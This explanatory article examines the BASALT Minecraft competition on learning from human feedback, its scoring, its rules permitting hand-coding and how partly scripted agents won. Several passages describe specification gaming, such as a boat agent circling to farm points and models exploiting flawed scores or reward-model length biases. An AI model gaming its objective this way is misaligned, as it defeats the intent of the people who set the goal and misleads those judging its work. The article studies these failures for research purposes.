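# Hand-engineered shortcuts and general learning in benchmarks of intent-following

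## What do these benchmarks try to measure, and what counts as a shortcut?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks start from a written goal and test how well a system reaches it. A smaller group tests whether a system can first find out what people want from recordings of people doing the task, people's judgements of its attempts, or a description in plain words. Researchers call this learning from human feedback, where "feedback" means any information people give about what they want. BASALT, a competition in the video game Minecraft held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, tests this ability. Its organisers believed it was the first competition to do so with agents that act step by step.

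A system may score well on such a benchmark because it learned what people wanted, or because its developer read the task description and wrote the answer into the code. Hand-engineering means putting a developer's knowledge of one task into a system, as rules, scripts, features or a fixed division into steps. It becomes a shortcut when it lets the system score well without the ability that the benchmark's designers meant to measure.

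### Tasks without a usable reward function

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a number calculated by a formula called the reward function. Somebody has to write that formula, which is easy for chess (a win is worth one point). For most things that people want, the formula is a stand-in for the real goal, and an agent can score well on it without achieving that goal.

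The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would track the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

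The learning algorithm worked correctly. As Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way*, the fault would have been hard to spot by reading the formula, because awarding points for items along a path is a sensible way to encourage an agent to follow the path, unless the items respawn. The same formula might well have produced a boat that raced on a map without the lagoon.

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, which set out BASALT, trace the problem to how training uses a reward function. Training treats the function as defining the best behaviour in every situation, including those the designer never imagined, when it is only one piece of evidence about what the designer wants. For some tasks, nobody can write even a decent first draft of a reward function. A program can check whether an agent has poured out a bucket of water, but it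 is much harder to write one that checks whether the resulting waterfall is beautiful.

OpenAI's post suggested getting the missing information from people, either by having the agent imitate them or by having them evaluate its attempts. In BASALT, a demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, which pairs what was on the screen with the player's key presses and mouse movements twenty times a second. The simplest way to use these recordings is behavioural cloning, which trains a neural network to predict the person's action from the screen and then has the network play by taking the actions it predicts. This needs no reward function, but it tends to neglect rare actions, even when the task depends on them. The baseline agent that BASALT's organisers built this way learned to walk up to waterfalls but seldom made one, presumably because pouring water is a tiny fraction of the recorded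 actions, and an agent that never pours still predicts the person's actions correctly nearly all the time.

Comparisons are the other common kind of feedback: a person watches two attempts and picks the better one. A standard model of that choice, which the proposal offers as a way to simulate a judge, gives the probability of preferring attempt 1 to attempt 2 as

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂))

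where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two attempts and β sets how consistently the judge picks the better one. Equal attempts give one half. With β = 1 and a gap of 2 in reward, the better attempt wins about 88 percent of the time. Researchers can also run the model backwards: they collect real choices, then search for the reward function under which those choices would have been likely.

### BASALT's tasks

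Before BASALT, researchers usually tested these methods on ordinary reinforcement-learning benchmarks and checked whether the trained agent scored highly under the benchmark's own reward function. Shah and colleagues argue that an agent can do well in such environments without being told the goal. In many Atari games, an agent driven only by curiosity plays rather well, because wrong moves get it stuck or killed. In Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, an agent that receives the same reward at every step reaches about a third of expert performance, because staying upright is much of the task. Doing well without being told the goal is much harder in Minecraft, because players pursue many different goals and nothing in the world pushes an agent towards building an animal pen.

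The four tasks come with a short English description and no reward function. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, their retrospective on the 2022 competition, reprint the instructions that entrants saw:

- **Find a cave.** The agent starts on a plain and has three minutes to get inside a cave. Digging down from the surface to reach one is against the rules.
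- **Make a waterfall.** The agent starts in the mountains with water and tools. Within five minutes it must build a beautiful waterfall, move to a good viewpoint and take a "scenic picture". Minecraft has no camera, so the agent marks the moment of the photograph by throwing a snowball (in 2021) or pressing Escape (in 2022).
- **Pen animals.** The agent starts in or near a village with fences, gates and food that attracts animals. In five minutes it must build a pen next to a house and get at least two animals of one species into it, with no other species inside and no harm to the village.
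- **Build a village house.** The agent has twelve minutes and materials for several regional styles. The house must match its neighbours and stand in a sensible place, and the agent must finish by turning slowly to show the walls and roof.

A program could check some of this, such as the number of animals in a pen, but the terms "beautiful", "sensible" and "in the style of the village" are included because a program could not judge them.

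*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) turns the competition into a standing benchmark. In its version, the agent sees roughly what a player sees, a colour image of 640 by 360 pixels twenty times a second, and responds with key presses and mouse movements. Agents in 2021 also received their inventory and the item in their hand as data. Entrants could not extract anything else from the game's internals, such as the location of the nearest cave, but the rules allowed nearly any other method. The organisers supplied demonstrations to learn from, and the published set contains almost 14,000 videos, totalling 361 hours of play.

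Human judges score the agents by comparing them in pairs. Each judge sees the task description and two side-by-side videos of different agents attempting the task from the same starting point in the same generated world. In 2022, judges first answered specific questions. For the waterfall task, these included whether each player had made a waterfall, which had chosen the better location, which took the better picture and which seemed more human-like. Judges then gave an overall verdict of left, right or draw, with a written justification of at least 100 characters. Sixty-five paid workers who had passed a short quiz on Minecraft produced 3,049 usable comparisons. The organisers preferred pairs to marks out of ten because most attempts were partial failures, and a half-built pen is hard to score except by comparing it with another.

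### From verdicts to scores

BASALT turns thousands of verdicts into a ranking using TrueSkill, a rating method that Microsoft Research developed to match players on Xbox Live. TrueSkill describes each competitor by two numbers, an estimate of skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. It assumes that a competitor's performance varies around their skill from match to match, that the better performance wins, and that two performances within a small margin of each other make a draw.

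After each match the method updates both estimates by Bayes' rule. An expected result barely changes them, while a surprising one changes them a lot, and a newcomer's estimate changes more than that of a competitor with a long record. On the Xbox scale everyone starts at 25 with an uncertainty of 25/3. With the settings that Herbrich, Minka and Graepel give in the original paper, *TrueSkill*, a competitor whose true skill is about 4 points higher than an opponent's should win roughly three matches in four. They also note that a match is most informative when its result is hardest to predict, so BASALT's organisers chose each pair of videos to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible.

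An agent can be good at waterfalls and hopeless at houses, so every task has its own ratings, and the organisers then had to combine four ratings into one. They did it by rescaling each task:

normalised score = (x − mean) / max(standard deviation, 1)

Here x is an agent's estimated skill on the task, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the competitors' estimates on that task. The final score adds or averages the results over the four tasks. Subtracting the mean puts an average competitor at zero, and dividing by the standard deviation stops any one task from dominating. The divisor has a floor of 1 because, if all the agents failed in much the same way, the standard deviation would be tiny and dividing by it would turn trivial differences into large ones.

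In *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022), all the house-building scores lie within 0.3 of each other, while TrueSkill's uncertainty about a single entry was typically around 0.7, so the differences are mostly noise. Without the floor on the standard deviation, the top house score would have been about 2 instead of 0.18. Redoing the whole table with the plain standard deviation also changes the winner. The first-placed team, whose agent was partly scripted, drops to fourth, and the runner-up, which relied on imitation learning, comes first. The floor still looks like the sounder rule, given how noisy the house scores were. But it favours a huge lead on one task over modest leads on several, and a good script for one task can produce such a lead.

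All these scores rate an agent relative to the others entered, so a 0.6 from 2021 and a 0.6 from 2022 do not necessarily describe equally good agents.

### Degrees of hand-engineering

Every agent's design includes some knowledge of the task, so hand-engineering is a matter of degree. A rough test for any component is how much of the agent's finished behaviour a reader could predict from the code without seeing any training data.

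Scripted actions fix the most of an agent's behaviour in advance. GoUp, a team in the 2022 competition, built its houses with fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors, so someone reading the code could roughly sketch the house beforehand. Dividing a task into steps by hand fixes less. GoUp's members noticed that all four tasks have the same outline (walk around, search for a target, then do the job) and built the agent around it, but they trained neural networks to recognise the targets. Choosing features by hand fixes less still. KAIROS, a team in 2021, chose twelve classes for its agent to sort what it saw into, such as caves, mountains, animals and water, and a network learned to recognise them from about 82,000 hand-labelled images.

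Reward shaping means paying an agent for progress on the way to a goal as well as for reaching it. BASALT's main tasks have no reward to shape, but the 2022 competition had a practice task, making a diamond shovel, that paid out each time the agent obtained the next item it needed. The designer supplies the order of the steps and the agent still has to discover how to carry them out. Badly chosen payments can change which behaviour is best. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give the boat race as a case of this, although by OpenAI's account the points were the game's own score and not an addition. There is a safe form, which Ng and colleagues found in 1999 and *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) restates. Give every state s a potential φ(s), for instance the distance the boat has covered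 around the course, and for each move from s to s′ pay

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Over a whole run these payments cancel except for the first and last terms, so a boat that circles back to where it began gains nothing by it. Learning speeds up and the best behaviour stays the same.

Tuning is the mildest form of hand-engineering, and every entry used some hand-engineering. Obsidian, another 2021 team, used one imitation-learning algorithm on all four tasks and changed little between them except the input and action formats, model size, training sequence length and training time. But it also deleted idle moments from the demonstrations and stopped its agent from ending an episode unless the agent was confident enough.

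### Shortcuts, spurious cues and faulty scores

"Shortcut" has other meanings in machine learning, and the differences matter because the remedies are different.

One kind of shortcut is a spurious cue that a model picks up from its training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a network that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly by a metal token in the image, and to guess from how common pneumonia was there. They also trained a network to tell stars from moons using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by position, so it did well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes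 moved. Developers don't intend shortcuts of this kind, and can expose them by testing the model on data where the cue no longer holds.

The boat is a different case. Krakovna and colleagues call it specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Because the agent is already doing what the score rewards, the remedy is a better score. Current large models do this too, and *AI Finds A Way* collects examples. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates exploits that a model learns during training from those it finds in a flawed task description once the model is in use.

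Developers often train a reward model on human comparisons and then train a second system to score highly on it. *DynaCF* (2026) notes that reward models tend to pick up surface features such as length and formatting. These spurious cues can make the scores faulty, and the second system can then earn reward by writing at length.

When a developer builds in a shortcut, the system may still do the task correctly. GoUp's walls are real walls, and a judge is right to prefer them to a heap of misplaced blocks. But the score doesn't show that the system has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Better judging does not help, because the judges see the video and not the code.

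Testing agents in unseen worlds helps only a little. BASALT does this in its final tests, which catches an agent that has memorised a map, but the four tasks stay the same and the developers knew them from the start. In the toy example, this is like testing with new stars and moons that are still in their usual corners.

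## Why did the designers of BASALT allow hand-coding?

BASALT's organisers knew that entrants would have months to study the four task descriptions and write code for them. They deliberately allowed this, and most of their reasons are sound. But they also assumed, with less justification, that a task that is hard to score is also hard to script.

### Environments that reveal the goal

An experiment can show that an algorithm learned a goal from people only if the algorithm could not have found the goal without them. The Atari games and Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, do not meet this condition.

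*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) trained agents on 54 standard environments, including the Atari games, without using the score. The agents were rewarded only for curiosity. Each agent predicted what would happen next, and its reward was larger the further off the prediction was. This was often enough for a good score, because an agent that dies usually returns to an opening scene it has seen many times and can easily predict. It finds new things by staying alive and getting further, which is also how a player scores points. Rohin Shah, BASALT's lead organiser, gave Pong as an extreme case in his AI alignment newsletter. The player either hits the ball back or loses, so there are few other goals to pursue.

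The Hopper result needs some arithmetic. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains two networks against each other. One of them, the discriminator, looks at a situation s and an action a and estimates D(s, a), the probability that the pair came from the demonstrations and not from the agent. The agent earns a reward for passing as the demonstrator, often by the formula

r(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a))

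Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and always outputs one half. The reward is then log 2, about 0.69, at every step, whatever the agent does, so the agent can earn more only by lasting longer. A run in Hopper ends when the robot falls, so the agent learns to stay upright. Hopper's own reward function gives a point for every step the robot stays up, plus a reward for forward speed, and a run lasts at most 1,000 steps. A robot that stands still therefore scores about 1,000, which explains the figure of a third of expert performance.

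In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), Kostrikov and colleagues, who reported this result, also examined a second common formula, r(s, a) = log D(s, a). This reward can never be positive, so the agent loses something at every step and cannot learn that survival is worth anything. With the same uninformative discriminator, the robot would do best to fall over at once. The choice of formula thus decides whether the robot stands or falls before it has learned anything from a demonstration. Researchers often used the first formula for tasks that reward survival and the second for tasks that penalize each step, which put knowledge of the task into experiments meant to test imitation.

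Shah also argues that published results on benchmarks with known reward functions may overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Researchers can adjust their algorithm's settings until it scores well on the known function, but someone with a vague real-world goal has no such function to check against.

BASALT's open world and vaguely worded tasks were meant to remove these problems. The vagueness also rules out automatic scoring, because anyone with a program that could score attempts could use it as a reward function. Humans therefore judge the attempts, and they would give a very low mark to a hopping robot that stood still.

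### One ban and two budgets

People who build AI systems for actual use can choose any method that works, and Shah and colleagues wanted the competition to match those conditions as closely as possible. Under their "no-holds-barred" approach, entrants could write their own reward functions, script the agent's movements, label images or ignore the demonstrations altogether. The sister competition, MineRL Diamond, instead restricted methods to keep knowledge of the game out of the agents.

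The organisers allowed hand-coding with one exception. They banned teams from taking data from Minecraft's internals, because real-world developers usually have no perfect simulator to consult. The ban covered training as well as the finished agent. For instance, teams could not read from the game whether the agent was in a village and reward it for being there, even if the finished agent worked from the screen alone. They also could not use the game engine to generate many pictures of trees to train a tree detector.

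Besides the ban, the organisers limited computing and human feedback. Their draft suggested about $100 of computing and five hours of feedback for each task; the final rules allowed four days of computing and ten hours of live feedback for all four tasks together. Shah and colleagues said limits would let them afford to retrain the leading entries, allow poorer teams to compete, and make entrants use feedback efficiently. To enforce the rules, they planned to read the leading teams' code, run the training again and check that the new agents behaved like those submitted.

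The 2022 rules, published as AIcrowd's *MineRL BASALT Competition*, explicitly allowed teams to use knowledge of the game in their code, including "hardcoded rules to move the player around". They were stricter about learned components. Teams could upload at most 30 megabytes of their own data and models, and they could not use outside models trained on Minecraft, except for a set that OpenAI had trained on videos of people playing.

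Permissive rules also saved the organisers work. In their retrospective on the 2021 contest, Shah and colleagues report that entrants asked hardly any questions about the rules, since any method of solving a task would count as progress. Milani and colleagues observe that strict rules require organisers to check every entry and to keep explaining what is allowed.

The budgets weaken the real-world argument, though. They limit the computing and human feedback that learning algorithms need, but not the programmers' time that scripts need. The planned schedule for 2021 gave teams 100 days between the launch and the deadline, and the 2022 rules set no limit on team size. A hand-written routine for building a wall takes up almost no space and needs no training.

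*Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes how these limits shaped the agent built by KAIROS, the team that won in 2021. The team ruled out ordinary reinforcement learning because they had no reward signal and little computing time. They had 40 to 80 demonstrations of each task, some of them failures, and behavioural cloning on so few produced weak agents. They also tried GAIL and found it infeasible within the limits. So they wrote much of the agent by hand. A company in the same position could have paid for more demonstrations or computing, and a competition that let teams do the same might have seen less scripting.

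Shah and colleagues wanted general methods, and they hoped that counting all four tasks towards the final score would discourage code written for just one. But a team that knows all four tasks can write a script for each, and the scoring formula favours a very large lead on a single task.

### The argument over heuristics in July 2021

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) published the launch notice, *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches*, dated 9 July 2021. Seven CHAI members were helping to run the competition. That month, readers of an online forum argued about the rules with one of the organisers.

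One reader found the competition less interesting than it had first seemed because entrants could use handcrafted reward functions and heuristics (rules of thumb that a programmer writes into the agent). The reader would have preferred that developers not know the tasks in advance, so that the AI had to learn each one from demonstrations or a description.

The organiser replied that people who deploy AI systems do know the task in advance, and that the competition should not ban strategies they could use in practice. The organiser also argued that allowing hand-coding tests a claim AI safety researchers often make, that reward functions are hard to specify. Researchers who believe this should be able to choose tasks on which people still fail when allowed to write any reward function they like.

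The organisers were less confident about heuristics, and conceded that the four tasks might be simple enough for heuristics to solve even though real tasks are not. They still predicted that heuristics would not suffice unless somebody put so much effort into designing them that building a system that learns from demonstrations would have been quicker.

The critic was not persuaded, because making a waterfall still looked solvable with a massive amount of work and no machine learning, and such a success would not carry over to more complex tasks. The critic would not have minded the loose rules if the task had been to follow arbitrary instructions in plain language. The organiser agreed that a solution without machine learning was possible, but said that the team had thought about how to solve its candidate tasks with heuristics and had dropped a couple of them as a result.

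Another participant defended the rules for a different reason, arguing that learning an unknown task purely from demonstrations or a description was too big a jump for researchers to make at once. Researchers needed easier steps first, they said, such as known tasks and permission to use heuristics. Someone replied that suitable machine-learning techniques already existed.

The prediction would be wrong if a team built an agent out of heuristics in no more time than a good learning system takes to build, and judges rated it at least as highly as the best learned agents. A contest in which capable teams put similar effort into both approaches and the heuristics lost would support the prediction. A scripted agent that won after years of work would still fit it, because of the exception for great effort. A contest in which nobody seriously tried heuristics would not be evidence either way.

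The prediction is hard to check. The rules did not ask for a record of programming hours, so the exception for effort cannot be applied precisely. The word "suffice" is also ambiguous. If the prediction means that heuristics would lose to learning, the first-place finishes of partly scripted agents in 2021 and 2022 count against it. If it means that heuristics would not do the tasks properly, it could still be right, because those agents were well below human players overall. Both winners also used trained networks, which makes the prediction harder to check. Goecks and colleagues tested a version of their agent that they labelled "engineered", but it replaced only the learned navigation and kept the image classifier they had trained on hand-labelled frames.

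The same organiser also predicted, more casually, that once BASALT became a standing benchmark for research, people would be unlikely to write papers about special-case heuristics because such papers would be embarrassing. In December 2021, however, Goecks and colleagues published their winning design with "knowledge engineering" in the title, and presented the mixture of learned and hand-built parts as a contribution. They were describing a competition entry, though, which is not quite the case the organiser had in mind.

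### Hard to score, easy to script

The organisers could be right about reward functions and wrong about heuristics, because a script only has to produce one acceptable behaviour from each starting point. A reward function has to rank every behaviour that might come up in training, including very strange ones, since the agent will search for whatever scores highest.

In the waterfall task, a reward function has to give high scores to beautiful waterfalls but not to ugly ones, or to anything that merely resembles a waterfall in the pixels. A script only has to make the agent climb until the ground drops away, pour the water, walk a short distance, turn round and throw the snowball. The programmer decides in advance what would look good, so the code doesn't need a way to evaluate beauty.

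For each starting situation, there is a set of behaviours that people would accept from the agent. A reward function is safe to train on only if its highest-scoring behaviour is in that set, so whoever writes it has to describe the set well enough to keep everything else from scoring higher. Someone writing a script needs only one acceptable behaviour for each situation, or for most of them. A vague goal makes the boundary of the set hard to describe, but it can make scripting easier because the set is often large. Many different waterfalls, for example, are beautiful enough.

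A task can also be hard to hand-code even when success is easy to check. A short program can determine who has won a game of Go, yet decades of hand-written rules for choosing moves never produced a player as strong as the best professionals.

Scripts become hard to write when the right behaviour varies between situations in ways nobody can list beforehand. In an example from Shah and colleagues' proposal, Alice asks an AI assistant to buy her a diamond necklace, not realising that she would then be unable to pay her rent. A human assistant would probably point this out and ask her to confirm, but no programmer could list in advance every case in which the AI assistant should do the same. Someone in the forum discussion gave another example, the task of answering an Amazon customer's query correctly. The developer of such a system knows the task in advance, as the organisers said developers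 do, but not which obscure fault the next customer will have encountered.

BASALT's tasks are vague but not nearly as varied. The agent starts each waterfall attempt in the same kind of terrain, with the same kind of equipment and the same task. Minecraft's openness doesn't make hand-coding much harder either. The many goals an agent could pursue are an obstacle for an algorithm that has to work out which one people want, but a developer who has read the task description already knows which one.

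The ban on simulator data did make part of the scripting hard. With exact block positions, a programmer could have had the agent walk straight to the nearest cave. Entrants in 2021 had to find caves in 64-by-64-pixel images, and hardly anyone could write reliable rules for that. The winning teams in both years therefore trained networks to recognise what was on the screen, but left much of the deciding and building to code. Labels that mark a picture as containing a cave are information from people, but only about what is in the picture, not about what anyone wants the agent to do.

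### A working system or a comparison of methods

Hand-engineering is legitimate for someone who needs an agent that works, since leaving out a useful routine on principle would only make the agent worse. Goecks and colleagues argue for it when human experts understand the parts of a task and there is little feedback data, which is a common situation. Their partly scripted agent had a hand-written routine that got it out of the water whenever a classifier detected that it was swimming. The agent trained purely by behavioural cloning had no such routine, and they think this is why judges found it less human-like, even though it had learned only from humans.

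Allowing hand-coding makes it hard to tell which learning method is better. Suppose one team has the better algorithm and a second team has a worse one plus a good script for building pens. The judges rightly prefer the second team's pens, so its algorithm ranks first. A researcher who then picks that algorithm for a new task gets the worse algorithm without the script, which only builds pens. The score combines the method, the developers' knowledge of Minecraft and the hours they put in, and nobody can separate these from the ranking alone.

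The organisers' aims are closer to the second case. Shah and colleagues wrote that they wanted to promote research on learning from human feedback, and to encourage general solutions over task-specific ones. Their rules were too loose for that purpose. They had good reason to let people try to write reward functions, since failure would have supported their claim, but the same rules also allowed scripts, and the argument about reward functions gave them no reason to expect scripts to fail.

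Milani and colleagues acknowledge in their account of the 2022 contest that there is usually some way to place high in competitions of this kind without meaningfully following the intent. In response, they kept the rules open and added prizes for interesting research. Each of five advisers chose one team to receive $1,000, and could pick an ambitious approach even if it had scored poorly. The top three teams on the leaderboard received $7,000, $4,000 and $3,000.

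KAIROS entered again that year and this time followed the intent closely, with an agent that learned from demonstrations and from people's comparisons of its attempts. It finished slightly below the organisers' behavioural-cloning baseline, and one adviser gave it a research prize. For future contests, Milani and colleagues recommend a more varied set of baselines, so that teams have working examples of what the organisers want. That would make it easier to start with a learning method, but a team that wanted the $7,000 would still have good reason to write scripts.

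## How did partly scripted agents win BASALT?

The winning agents of 2021 and 2022 had nearly the same design. Trained neural networks recognised what was on the screen and moved the agent around, while hand-written code chose what to do next and did most of the building. In both years, the winner's lead came from tasks where a script did the building.

### KAIROS, the 2021 winner

KAIROS was a team of four researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory, Columbia University and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Goecks and colleagues describe the team's agent as having an image classifier, an estimate of its own position, a navigation policy learned from demonstrations, and a state machine, which is a program that switches between fixed behaviours when stated conditions are met.

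The classifier learned its twelve classes from 81,888 labelled frames. One class, for instance, was open ground about six blocks square, where a pen or small house would fit. More than half of the labels (54 percent) were "none", and only 1.3 percent marked the inside of a cave. A network trained on that mixture could do well by nearly always answering "none", so the team sampled each class i with the weight

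1 − Nᵢ/M

where Nᵢ is the number of labels in the class and M is the total number of labels. This gives "none" a weight of 0.46 and the inside of a cave 0.99. The labelling apparently did not count towards the ten-hour limit on live feedback. None of the leading teams used any, according to Shah and colleagues.

Some of the agent's routines needed to know where it was. To lead a cow back to a pen, for instance, it had to remember where both of them were. The rules did not let the team read coordinates from the game, so they calculated the agent's position from its own actions. A Minecraft character walks at 4.317 metres per second and the game runs at 20 frames per second, so every frame of walking adds 0.216 metres in the direction θ that the agent is facing:

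x ← x + 0.216 cos θ

y ← y + 0.216 sin θ

The agent's estimated direction is the sum of all its turns. Sprinting adds 0.281 metres per frame to the estimated distance, and sprinting while jumping adds 0.356. The agent used these estimates to keep a map, on which it marked whatever the classifier recognised. The calculation assumes flat ground and no obstacles. If the agent walks against a wall for ten seconds, its position on the map moves 43 metres even though the agent stays still, and the team found no reliable way to detect this.

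The navigation policy was the only part of the agent that learned how to act. The team removed everything except movement from the demonstrations and trained a network for each task to imitate the players' movements. The policy was meant to bring the agent to a place where a script could take over.

To build pens and houses, the script replayed the actions that a human player had recorded while building one. A programmer had chosen the recording from the demonstrations and set the condition for starting it, so the agent learned nothing from it. The same actions would presumably produce much the same house in a desert village as in a snowy one, though the task asks for a house in the local style.

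### One waterfall from start to finish

The agent starts in the mountains with two buckets of water, some tools and a snowball. The navigation policy controls it at first, and it climbs and wanders roughly as the recorded players did. The classifier checks the images as they come in. If the agent falls into water, the scripted escape routine takes over.

When the classifier detects that the agent is at the top of a mountain, the state machine switches from navigation to building. The agent first places extra blocks to make the waterfall taller. It then looks down, takes out a bucket and pours the water. Finally, it walks away from the waterfall, turns round and throws the snowball, which marks the photograph and ends the episode.

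The learned parts got the agent to a suitable cliff. The programmers supplied everything after that, including the aesthetic judgements that a waterfall should start high up, that extra height improves it, and that the photographer should stand some way off. The classifier had a label for a good view of a waterfall, but in the sequence that Goecks and colleagues list, the agent walks, turns and takes the photograph without checking for that label.

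### Obsidian and NotYourRL

The teams in second and third place in 2021 relied on learning. Obsidian, the runner-up, used a method called inverse Q-learning (IQ-Learn). A Q-function, written Q(s, a), estimates how much reward an agent will collect in total if it takes action a in situation s and acts well afterwards. Reinforcement learning normally starts from known rewards and works out Q. IQ-Learn starts from demonstrations and looks for a Q-function under which the demonstrators' actions are good choices. The agent can then act by favouring actions with high values. The Q-function also implies a reward function,

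r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

where V(s′) is the expected value of the situation that comes next and γ is the discount on later rewards. Earlier methods of this kind needed one training loop inside another, and IQ-Learn needs only one. Obsidian's agent also practised in the game and learned from its own attempts alongside the demonstrations.

Obsidian gave its network a memory that carries information from one frame to the next. This helped the agent learn to swim, which requires repeating the same action over many frames. In the waterfall task, it also helped the agent learn to stay near the waterfall and end the episode after pouring the water, instead of wandering off. Shah and colleagues call this a significant difference between success and failure on the task. KAIROS hard-coded the equivalent behaviour.

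NotYourRL, the third-placed team, planned to use comparisons as well as demonstrations, by training a reward model on people's choices between short clips and then training the agent to score well on that model. The team lacked the time to collect these choices, so it generated them by rule. Clips of humans always ranked above clips of the agent, which always ranked above clips of random play. Later clips ranked above earlier ones because the team assumed that most of the reward comes near the end of an episode.

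The reward model predicted these artificial choices with more than 80 percent accuracy on all four tasks, but training with it did not visibly improve the agent. The clips may have been easy to tell apart without containing much information about the task. NotYourRL left the reward model out of its final entry and submitted a network trained by imitation. So none of the three leading agents in 2021 had learned from people's comparisons of its attempts.

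### The 2021 leaderboard

Shah and colleagues published these normalised scores for the top four teams and the behavioural-cloning baseline. The last column averages the three tasks other than the waterfall.

| Team | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average | Average without waterfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 | −0.05 |
| obsidian | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
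| NotYourRL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| mina | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.14 |

KAIROS won because of its performance on the waterfall task. Its combined score on the other three tasks was about average for the field, close to the baseline, and far below those of obsidian and NotYourRL.

The differences in score between tasks fit the agent's design. The cave task had almost nothing to script, because the agent only had to walk until the classifier detected the inside of a cave and then throw the snowball. KAIROS scored about the same as the baseline there. The pen task had a building script, but the agent also had to find live animals and lead them home using a map that drifted, which may be why the script helped so little. Making a waterfall takes only a cliff and a short sequence of actions,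 because the water then flows down on its own.

KAIROS's lead on the waterfall task is too large to be noise. It scored 2.6 points above the next team, and the typical uncertainty of a single score was about 0.7. Its first place overall is much less certain, because its average over the four tasks was only 0.06 higher than obsidian's. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, each average has an uncertainty of up to about 0.35, and the difference between two averages has an uncertainty of up to about 0.5. Shah and colleagues say that a second round of judging could plausibly have reordered the top three, although all three were clearly ahead of everyone else.

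In 2021, a team could tie for first place with a good script for one task and roughly baseline performance on the rest, so the result does not show that partly scripted agents were better than learned ones. There were also few learned entries. Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks, and only about five used their own method instead of modifying or extending the baseline code.

### KAIROS tests its own agent

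Goecks and colleagues tried to measure what each part of their agent contributed. They compared the full agent, which they call "hybrid", with an "engineered" version, a behavioural-cloning agent and the human demonstrations. Seven people made 268 comparisons between pairs of videos, drawn from a set of ten videos for each competitor on each task. The TrueSkill ratings for who did the task best were:

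| Task | Cloning | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 24.32 | 24.29 | 25.14 | 32.90 |
| Waterfall | 15.16 | 23.16 | 26.53 | 24.39 |
| Pen | 21.87 | 23.56 | 26.49 | 33.89 |
| House | 19.83 | 25.81 | 23.81 | 39.05 |
| All tasks | 20.30 | 24.21 | 25.49 | 32.56 |

Both versions with scripts scored well above cloning overall. As on the leaderboard, the scripts made a large difference in the waterfall task but none in the cave task, where the three agents scored within a point of each other.

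The evidence that the hybrid is better than the engineered version is much weaker. With TrueSkill's standard settings, a gap of 1.28 means that the hybrid would win a little under 60 percent of matches. The published uncertainties are 1.40 for the hybrid and 1.46 for the engineered version, so their ranges overlap. These figures average the uncertainties on the separate tasks, which is a pessimistic way to combine them. Treating the tasks as independent would halve both figures, but the gap would still be only about 1.3 times its uncertainty. The engineered version also scored higher than the hybrid on the house-building task.

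The "engineered" version also kept the trained classifier, and differed only in moving randomly instead of using learned navigation. Learned navigation was at most modestly better than random movement. The team did not build a version that combined the same classifier with learned building. It also did not build one without machine learning, so this test doesn't show how well hand-written rules would have worked alone.

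On the waterfall task, judges rated the hybrid above the human players. They preferred it in 70 percent of direct comparisons, but the 268 comparisons were spread over four tasks and six pairings, an average of only about eleven per pairing on each task. Goecks and colleagues also say that the human players were not always able or willing to do the task as described. The players took longer too, because they looked for the best spot, which the script did not do.

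### VPT, and what it changed in 2022

In 2022, every team could start with Video PreTraining (VPT), a set of OpenAI networks that could already move around in Minecraft. The rules on AIcrowd banned outside models trained on Minecraft but made an exception for VPT.

Behavioural cloning requires a record of which keys the player pressed, and videos on the internet don't include one. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, solved this by paying people to play while a program recorded their actions. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers what the player did at a given moment from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting an action in advance, because the later frames show its effect. If the view swings left, the player must have moved the mouse left. On recordings held back from training,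 the model identified 90.6 percent of key presses correctly.

The researchers then ran the model on about 70,000 hours of online video to fill in the missing actions. With those labels they trained VPT by ordinary behavioural cloning, which means minimising

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

where oₜ is the frame at time t, aₜ is the action that the inverse dynamics model assigned to it, and π is the probability that VPT gives to that action after seeing only the frames up to that point.

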